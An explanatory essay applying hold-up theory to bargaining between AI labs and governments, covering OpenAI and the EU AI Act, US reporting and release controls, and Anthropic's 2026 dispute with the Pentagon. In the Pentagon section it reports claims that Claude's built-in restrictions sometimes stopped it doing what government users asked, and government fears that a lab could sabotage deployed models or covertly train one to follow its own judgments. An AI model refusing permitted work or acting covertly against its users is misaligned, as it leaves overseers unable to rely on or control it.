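# Hold-up and bargaining power between AI labs and governments

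## The hold-up problem, and what labs and governments need from each other

In economics, hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side of a deal has made an investment that it cannot recover elsewhere. For example, a supplier might build a factory next to its one big customer. The customer then asks for a lower price, and the supplier gives way because it has nobody else nearby to sell to. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain why firms sometimes buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

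The idea is easy to apply to governments and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs invest in data centers and government products that pay off only if officials keep buying and permitting them. Government agencies build a lab's model into their work and then find it hard to remove. Executives and officials seldom mention hold-up in their disputes over these things, and it is an open question whether hold-up explains the disputes better than ordinary bargaining or coercion does. Answering that question requires a fairly exact understanding of the theory.

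### How an investment becomes a weakness

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the press's owner $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily fixed costs of $4,000 and running costs of $1,500. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim to be having a bad year and cut the rate almost to $3,500, and the owner still does better by accepting the cut than by switching customers. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 at risk an appropriable quasi-rent. The owner needs that income to justify having bought the press, but not to keep running it. An investment like this, worth much more inside one relationship than outside it, is called a relationship-specific investment.

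Hold-up can occur without a monopoly, even if dozens of press owners competed for the publisher's business at the start. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how a contest among many bidders turns into a relationship between parties with few alternatives to each other. Machinery can cause this change, but so can learning by doing, because some of what people learn is useful only with that one partner.

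The press owner can also squeeze the newspaper. Because a newspaper cannot delay printing, the owner can claim the press has broken down or threaten to remove it. Even an illegal threat gives the owner leverage if the damage would come before a court could act. Klein and colleagues think this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can print anywhere in the country, generally do not. They credit the phrase "hold up" to Victor Goldberg, who used it in a 1976 analysis of government regulation. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, adopted it for what the three had described.

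Williamson argues that nobody can write a contract detailed enough to prevent all this. People have limited foresight, so every complex contract is incomplete, meaning it does not settle every situation that may arise. Most of the gaps do no harm, but they cause trouble when something large and unexpected happens and each side depends on the other.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They called this power residual control rights. If a contract covers one print run of a book and the publisher then wants another, the owner of the press decides whether to print it and can charge for agreeing. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the definition to the power to stop others from using the asset. On that definition, a lab that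 runs its model on its own servers keeps most of the residual control, but it gives up much of that control if it installs a copy on a government's machines, whatever the contract says.

### The version that nobody builds

In an invented example, a lab can spend 60 to build a version of its model for one government. That version is worth 100 to the government and 10 to anyone else, so building it would create a net value of 40. If the two sides agreed on a price of 80 in advance and honored it, each would gain 20.

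Now suppose the government can reopen the price once the version exists. By then the lab has spent the 60 and can't recover it. If the talks fail, the lab gets its outside option of 10. Agreement produces 100, so the gain from agreeing is 90. An equal split of that gain leaves the lab with 10 + 45 = 55, which is 5 less than it spent. Because the lab foresees this loss, it does not build, and the net gain of 40 is never made. The government's freedom to renegotiate therefore leaves it with nothing, instead of the 20 it would have gained at the promised price.

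The result depends on the equal split, which is a common assumption; Hart and Moore use it as the prediction for bargainers in symmetric positions. The lab would break even if it kept five-ninths of the 90. With an equal split, it would also break even if the version were worth 20 elsewhere instead of 10, or if the government paid 5 of the cost up front and could not claw it back, so small changes in specificity or in who pays first can make the project viable.

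Hart and Moore use an example to show how ownership affects investment. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard one particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree, expects a third of the 240, which is 80, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef bargains only with the tycoon, since skippers are easy to replace, and so expects 120 and learns the cuisine. Each additional party with a veto reduces the investor's return. If the lab above also needed the consent of a second, independent agency, and the three split the gain equally, the lab would get 10 + 30 = 40.

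In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties renegotiate at no cost, so they put whatever they have built to its best use. All the waste comes from distorted earlier decisions about what to build. This makes real cases hard to find, because an investment that nobody made leaves no dispute to read about. When a dispute is visible, somebody did invest, and so either didn't foresee the hold-up or judged the risk worth taking.

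The standard remedies all require effort or money. A long contract fixes the terms before anyone invests, but the parties have to anticipate contingencies, watch for breaches and pay lawyers. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which canceled its uranium-supply contracts on grounds of "commercial impossibility" and set off years of litigation. Much enforcement is therefore informal, with a party that cheats losing future business. Williamson adds audits, private procedures for settling disputes, and "hostages", things of value that one side puts at risk to back its word. Without such safeguards, he expects some firms to make generic investments instead of specific ones, others to take the work in-house, and some deals never to happen.

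Common ownership removes the separate party that could hold up the other. Boeing contracted out the highly specialized fuselage of its 787 airliner to a supplier, Vought, and later bought the plant, which Williamson interprets as correcting a mistake. Grossman and Hart are less sure that merging solves the problem, because an owner cannot credibly promise to leave an acquired firm's managers alone. Those managers expect to lose part of what their effort earns, so they make less effort. For a lab and a state, common ownership would mean nationalization, which raises the same worry.

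### The government that cannot switch

Governments can also become dependent on a lab. Suppose a lab's model is worth 100 to a government and a rival's is worth 90. Losing the first model would then cost the government 10. Over the next year, agencies write software around the model, train staff on it and put it through security checks, until switching to the rival would cost 25. Losing the model would now cost 35, the 10 difference in value plus the 25 switching cost. If the lab can extract half of this loss by threatening to leave, it could extract 5 before the integration and 17.5 after it.

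A government that keeps a second supplier ready, with a signed contract and a tested connection, might bring the switching cost down to 5. Losing the first model would then cost 15, and the lab's threat would be worth 7.5. On these numbers, readiness is worth up to 10 to the government even if it never switches. But the government would still be paying for capacity that mostly sits idle. Klein and colleagues count such "standby facilities", which would otherwise not be worth having, among the real costs of opportunism.

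Only the 25 relates to hold-up. The lab could charge any customer the other 10 because its product is better, and it has that advantage from the first day of talks. Klein and colleagues draw the same distinction between quasi-rents and monopoly rents, and note that a firm can have either without the other.

### A counterparty that makes the law

A private customer that breaks a contract answers to a court it does not control, but a state can change the law that the court applies. Grossman and Hart allow for this briefly when they define ownership as every right over a machine except those the owner has signed away and those a government or anyone else has seized "by force". A state can take private property or its returns outright or by changing the rules. This is called expropriation, and no clause in a supply contract reliably prevents it.

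State promises therefore suffer from a commitment problem. Investors do not believe a promise when its maker will later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents this. In the first example, the government would have liked to bind itself to a price of 80, but governments are unusually hard to bind. The difficulty varies a good deal because, as Williamson notes, the supports for credible commitment differ between political jurisdictions. Independent courts and the wish to attract the next investor restrain many governments. But ministers leave office, and their successors may feel little obligation to keep a bargain they did not make.

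The best-known account of a state using this power is Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", from his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. A multinational company can choose among several countries, so the host government offers generous terms to attract it. The company then invests in a mine or an oil field, which it cannot move. Local competitors learn the business, the profits flowing abroad start to look excessive, and the company's fixed assets give the government leverage over it. The government raises taxes, adds conditions and, in the extreme case, seizes the whole operation.

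*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, applies Vernon's idea to data centers and chip plants in developing countries. Both require large investments tied to one location. Once the money is spent, a host government can raise a preferential tax rate that it agreed to earlier, reopen the terms for land or power, or require companies to keep data inside the country. According to the chapter, firms routinely invest under heavy regulation but fear sudden rule changes. They respond by demanding higher returns, committing for shorter periods or staying away, so the result is again underinvestment. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data center operators, which the chapter cites as a possible strain on public finances. The tax holiday also poses a commitment problem, because several later governments will have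 to keep a twenty-year promise.

Vernon's pattern applies to some AI assets more than others. Eden and colleagues report that it fitted the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s but fitted manufacturing much less well, especially in high technology. A company that keeps delivering new technology keeps the host country dependent on it. In one study of the Mexican car industry, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign manufacturers first wanted to enter, and the manufacturers gained power as they became part of the local economy. A data center resembles a mine, but a model that its maker replaces every few months is much more like the car industry. A government that seized the current version would own something that soon falls behind.

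Even in mining and oil, the outcome depended on allies. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, won nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had built none inside Chile, got nothing. Foreign oil companies defeated a Canadian energy program partly by enlisting the US government. An American lab may be able to enlist the US government in a dispute with a foreign regulator, but it has no comparably powerful outside government to turn to in a dispute with Washington.

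### What each side supplies

Each side holds things that the other needs, which is what makes threats possible in the first place.

| Supplier | What it supplies | What the other side loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Contracts | Revenue, and the value of anything built for that customer alone |
| State | Security clearances | The ability to work on classified systems |
| State | Electric power and permits | The use of data centers, finished or planned |
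| State | Export permission | Foreign customers, or foreign sites for advanced chips |
| State | Market access | All sales in the jurisdiction |
| Lab | Models | The functions that agencies have built on them |
| Lab | Staff | People who can adapt the system and explain its risks |
| Lab | Updates | Parity with rivals who have newer versions |

Most of the lab's spending goes on training a general-purpose model, which is not specific to any one buyer because it can serve millions of others. A government that is only a customer can therefore hold up only the lab's investment in what it built for that government, but one that controls access to a large market or licenses exports can threaten the return on far more.

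Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating the relationship between states and AI companies as zero-sum. They classify interactions by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other party. States strengthen AI companies with subsidies and priority access to chips and energy, and weaken them with fines, export controls or threats to cut them off from the grid. Companies strengthen states with military and surveillance tools, and weaken them by keeping their models closed to inspection or threatening to relocate. Singapore shows how help can turn into dependence. Its technology industry produced 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024, which gives companies in that industry an argument against strict oversight.

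The framework is a good inventory, but it doesn't cover how power changes over time. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they leave out countermeasures and long-run effects, such as a state coming to rely on surveillance tools that at first only added to its power. The hold-up argument is about this kind of change, in which help later becomes leverage.

### Telling hold-up from other kinds of pressure

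Much of the hard bargaining between labs and governments involves no hold-up. A government that is the only large buyer might offer 61 for the version that costs 60 to build. This is buyer power, not hold-up, because the lab has spent nothing yet and can refuse. A lab's threat to leave before anyone has installed its model is also ordinary bargaining, and is worth 5 in the example above.

Punishment is harder to separate from hold-up, because a government can punish a lab while renegotiating with it. Suppose the lab has built its version, and the government threatens to do 40 of damage to the lab's other business unless it gives way. The lab's outside option drops from 10 to −30. The gain from agreeing rises to 130, and an equal split leaves the lab with 35, compared with 55 under hold-up alone. The further loss of 20 comes from the government's power to hurt the lab, and the same threat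 would also put pressure on a lab that had never built anything for the government.

Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. What had each side sunk? Only spending that loses its value when this relationship ends should count.
2. What did the agreement leave open? Filling a gap is different from demanding that the other side give up a term already settled, a distinction that matters in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.
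3. Who changed the terms afterwards? Sometimes neither side did, and the two simply read the same words differently.
4. Did the threat gain force because of the sunk investment? The test is to imagine the same threat on the day before the money went out. If it would have worked just as well then, hold-up does not explain the result.

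## Bargaining over regulation: OpenAI in the EU, and US reporting and release controls

A regulator can hold up a lab even though it buys nothing from the lab and has no contract with it, because the lab may spend heavily under one set of rules and then face another. The government's leverage depends largely on when it makes its demand and where else the lab could earn its money back.

### OpenAI's talk of leaving Europe

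On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, a broad law on AI that the EU was then drafting. If OpenAI found that it could not, he said, it would "cease operating" in the EU, and he warned that some requirements might be technically impossible to meet (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

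Altman's main objection was to the draft's "high risk" category. As then worded, it might have covered general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and OpenAI would have had to meet additional safety requirements. Other draft provisions would have made labs disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023).

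Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to an AFP report carried by the Malay Mail. On May 26 Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. ITPro attributed the reversal to the backlash. But Altman had also told Reuters that he had heard the draft was going to "get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), so he may never have expected to have to choose between complying and leaving.

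Altman's words could have been a prediction, since a company that cannot comply with a law has to stop selling where the law applies. As a threat, they were credible only if compliance would have cost OpenAI more than its European business was worth. That seems unlikely, because the EU has about 450 million people and OpenAI could serve them with a model it had already trained for everyone else. OpenAI had also just faced a smaller version of this choice in Italy, where it blocked ChatGPT after the data protection authority acted against the service in March 2023, then changed its privacy practices and returned about four weeks later.

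If OpenAI had left, the EU would have lost a popular product, but ChatGPT was only six months old, and few European companies or agencies could have rebuilt their work around it by then. Officials had spent two years on the AI Act, but that work would have kept its value without OpenAI. OpenAI had spent heavily on training its models, but that spending would still have paid off in other countries. Neither side had made large investments that depended on the other, so this was ordinary bargaining rather than hold-up.

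The evidence that lobbying changed the draft is much stronger. TIME obtained records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried about general-purpose systems counting as high-risk. That September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

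The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on June 14, 2023, without that amendment or the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. This version instead gave developers of "foundation models" (powerful general-purpose models) a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME.

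OpenAI had made these requests eight months before Altman spoke in London. Parliament's committees backed the separate category for foundation models on May 11, almost two weeks before his threat, so the threat cannot have caused that change. OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused it either, because Microsoft and Google were asking for much the same thing.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, kept a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had pushed for looser rules in the last months of negotiation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties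 have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

OpenAI has meanwhile expanded in Europe. It opened an office in Dublin, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and announced a service for the German public sector with the software company SAP. But some labs have held back or delayed individual products in the EU. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU some weeks after the United States. A threat to withhold one product is more believable than a threat to leave, because the lab would lose far less.

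### Reporting to the US government

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required labs to give the government information but did not require them to change their models. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry and gather information from it for national defense. The Commerce Department had long used the information power, found in Title VII of the DPA, to survey industries that supply the military.

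A company had to report if it was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity, with the cutoff at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

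The reports had to cover training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (its learned numbers) and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required labs to report every quarter on work planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions. Commerce knew of no more than 15 companies above the thresholds.

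Critics objected that Congress had written the DPA to secure military supplies, not to supervise commercial software that the government wasn't buying. Others doubted that computing power was a good measure of danger, or worried that trade secrets could leak from a government database. Commerce never finished the rule. President Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

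Information alone can shift bargaining power. Suppose a lab can spend 60 to train a model that will earn 100, and an agency wants it to add a safeguard. If the safeguard costs 10, the lab still makes 30. If it costs 50, the lab would lose 10 and would not train the model. Only the lab knows the safeguard's cost, so it can claim 50 even if the cost is 10, and the agency may drop its demand for fear of losing the model. Test results and security plans make it harder for the lab to overstate the cost.

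Knowing the lab's schedule also helps the agency, whether it wants to avoid hold-up or exploit it. If the lab reports a training run six months ahead, the agency can protect it from hold-up by setting conditions before the lab has spent the 60. An opportunistic agency can instead wait until the lab has spent the money. The lab will then accept even the safeguard that costs 50, because releasing the model on those terms still brings in 50 and not releasing it brings in nothing.

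A later president could revive the reporting rule only if Title VII's information power is still in force. That power was due to expire with most of the DPA on September 30, 2026. On October 22, Trump invoked the Act to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described DPA money going to a natural gas pipeline. So Congress had evidently extended at least the Act's financing powers, but these uses don't show how long the extension lasts or whether it changed Title VII. Other parts of the Act also matter to labs, since the Pentagon has threatened to compel Anthropic under Title I.

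### Release controls in the summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began work on a system for checking such models before release. Much of the bargaining was about how long the government would get with a model. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for 180 days, a 90-day wait uses up half of that period and a 30-day wait uses up a sixth, unless the government can test the model while the lab is still finishing it. This was also ordinary bargaining, since both sides were arguing about a rule before it took effect.

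The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Labs may then give the government access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, but only for what that section authorizes. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and, like most executive orders, creates no right enforceable in court, so a lab that relied on it had no legal protection if the government changed course.

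Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12 it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by shutting off both models for all customers. Developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

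The government said it was concerned that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Officials feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that Anthropic said other public models could also find. Commerce did not publish the directive, so outsiders could not weigh its evidence against Anthropic's account.

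In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the work, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

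Meanwhile, OpenAI had its own model, GPT-5.6, ready. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, the first time the US government had asked this of an American lab before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit access to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed, calling the limits a short-term step toward wider availability, but objected to them as a long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

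The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) noted that even the list of covered models was unknown. Think tanks on both the left and the right say the system is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only.

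### Hold-up or safety regulation?

Anthropic's position in June closely fits the theory of hold-up. It had paid for training, released the models and signed up customers before the government acted, so it had reason to accept more burdensome conditions than it would have beforehand. The industry had also been counting on a hands-off policy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) calls the change an apparent "regulatory rug-pull".

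Export controls made this worse than anything the EU could have done in 2023. A lab can normally sell a general-purpose model elsewhere, but the June directive blocked foreign sales. It also stopped domestic sales, because it covered foreign nationals living in the United States. For almost three weeks, the value of both models depended on one department's consent.

The directive may have been open to legal challenge. Commerce can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, applying this rule to an AI model is a stretch, because the outputs a user might later request do not exist yet and Commerce has said that such potential access is not a release. Even so, a court might have acted too late to help, as in Klein and colleagues' printing-press example. If a model stays ahead for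 180 days, a 19-day shutdown takes up about a tenth of that time, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the full 180 days.

Some of the pressure on Anthropic had little to do with the cost of training. The company had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could obstruct it. A government could exploit that weakness in any company about to sell shares, whatever it had built, so this kind of pressure is closer to coercion than to hold-up.

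One reason to call it safety regulation is that a model cannot be tested before it exists, so any rule based on what a finished model can do will take effect after the lab has paid for the training. Drug regulators likewise reject medicines after companies have paid for the trials. Lutnick's conditions also matched the stated danger. They concerned security risks, testing protocols and malicious use, and he did not list a payment, a discount or a stake in the company. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, though critical, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

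But a drug company can read the approval standards before it pays for a trial, while Anthropic had no such standards to consult. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and added that the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge. On the public evidence, the administration had the leverage that hold-up requires but used it mostly to get safety commitments, which is better described as regulation without rules fixed in advance than as hold-up for gain.

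The labs' response suggests that they saw the missing rules as the main problem. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a process for reviewing models, and PYMNTS reported that some in the industry were even nostalgic for Biden-style regulation. Companies exposed to hold-up would likely want terms fixed in advance. Another, less flattering explanation is that a formal process may burden small competitors more than it burdens the largest labs.

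Any lab planning its next model also has to consider what a later official might ask for. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a well-intentioned regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly demanding control over a model's political content, or giving one party's campaign early access. Neither has been shown to have happened. Such a demand would have nothing to do with a model's safety, and a lab would find it much harder to refuse once training was complete.

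Foreign customers also risk losing access. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. In 2023, Breton was responding to a lab that talked of leaving the EU. By 2026, European companies relied far more on American models for their work, and the US government could cut off access even when the lab wanted to stay.

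## Anthropic and the Pentagon: usage limits reopened after deployment

Before the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had spent months fighting the company over a contract. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, on terms that prohibited two military uses. The department wanted those limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defense contractors. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government could do this.

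### What each side had invested

The fullest public account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists the facts neither side disputes. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and from March 2025 it supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

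The clearance is worth little outside US government work. Claude Gov is less specific to that work because it draws on technology that Anthropic also sells to other customers. The $200 million is a ceiling on what the department might pay, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic had spent and couldn't recover.

Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms restricting how customers use its models, was looser for the department than for ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The department granted the clearance and signed the July agreement with both limits in place.

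The department had invested too. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model cleared for classified work, and contractors had built it into products they sold to the military. When the department later ordered Claude's removal, it allowed 180 days, which suggests that switching was hard.

### From a new deployment to an ultimatum

The argument began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides were discussing whether to also put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department said that Anthropic must first replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits.

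Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traded draft language from December until early March. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in all department contracts for AI services. The clause had previously been a condition for joining one platform.

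Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense systems on security grounds. He would also stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

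Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

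### Who could do without whom

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. Other AI developers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban.

OpenAI's agreement shows that a lab could bargain over more than the wording of the clause. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" standard, but by its own account it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with cleared staff involved. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added explicit language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safety systems were "safety theater". If they work as OpenAI described, though, OpenAI kept the power to block some uses of its models, which is ownership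 in Hart and Moore's sense.

Anthropic had no such power over the models it had already delivered. Lin found that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Its influence came from the contract and from the models it had yet to deliver, because the department could get a newer Claude only by replacing the old one entirely. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and a company planning to exploit its customer's switching costs would be unlikely to offer to lower them.

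The government still needed Anthropic's cooperation for a while. In his order, Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, which suggests that agencies could not simply switch Claude off.

Anthropic's position then improved quickly. In April it briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing the model outside the company. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos within weeks, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use. This fits the pattern Eden and colleagues report for high technology.

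### The Defense Production Act as a threat

The Biden administration used the DPA's reporting powers, which are in Title VII. Hegseth's threat concerned Title I, which lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them ahead of its other work. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Forcing a company to take a contract on terms it rejects is much more unusual.

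Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who has analyzed the threat, separates an order for an existing product from an order for a new one. The two limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, so the department could say it wanted the same software without the usage policy. The government would have an easier case for ordering an existing product, but it could still lose. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that the usage policy was such a term.

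The government's case is harder when a limit is trained into Claude. If Claude declined a task, deleting a clause would not help, and the department would need Anthropic to retrain the model. Anthropic would then be making a model it doesn't sell, and the same Commerce rules let suppliers turn down orders for items they don't supply. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether the government was compelling speech.

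No court has settled these points, but an untested power can still be useful as a threat. In an invented example, a lab would be worse off by 30 if it gave way, by 100 if it fought in court and lost, and by nothing if it fought and won. The lab should give way if it thinks its chance of losing is above 30 percent, so a threat that would probably fail in court can still work. The government also has a reason not to carry out such a threat, because a defeat would weaken the same threat against every other lab.

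Hegseth chose the designation instead. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called it "political theater", a show of force that would not stick.

The two threats were hard to reconcile. Compelling Anthropic to provide its services would have implied that the company was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. Lin took this as evidence that the department didn't really fear sabotage. The positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a department can badly need a product and also distrust its supplier. But the designation required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department could have stopped buying Claude instead, and Lin found nothing to show which alternatives it had considered.

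### Two statutes and two results

The department relied on two laws, and Congress sent challenges under them to different courts.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: injunction for Anthropic | April 8: refusal to suspend the designation |
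| Main ruling | August 27: summary judgment for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: 2–1 for the government |

Lin also considered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors working with Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a prior hearing and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. That statute covers certain national security systems and does not let the secretary make contractors drop a company from unrelated work.

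Much of the factual dispute was about sabotage. A four-page memorandum by Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. By the summer the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and argued instead that the company might secretly train a future model to follow its own moral judgments. Fortune (2026) reported that at a July hearing the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. The government conceded that this worry applies to any lab's model. The worry would also have remained if Anthropic had signed the clause, a point Lin used against the government.

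The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war. It then upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

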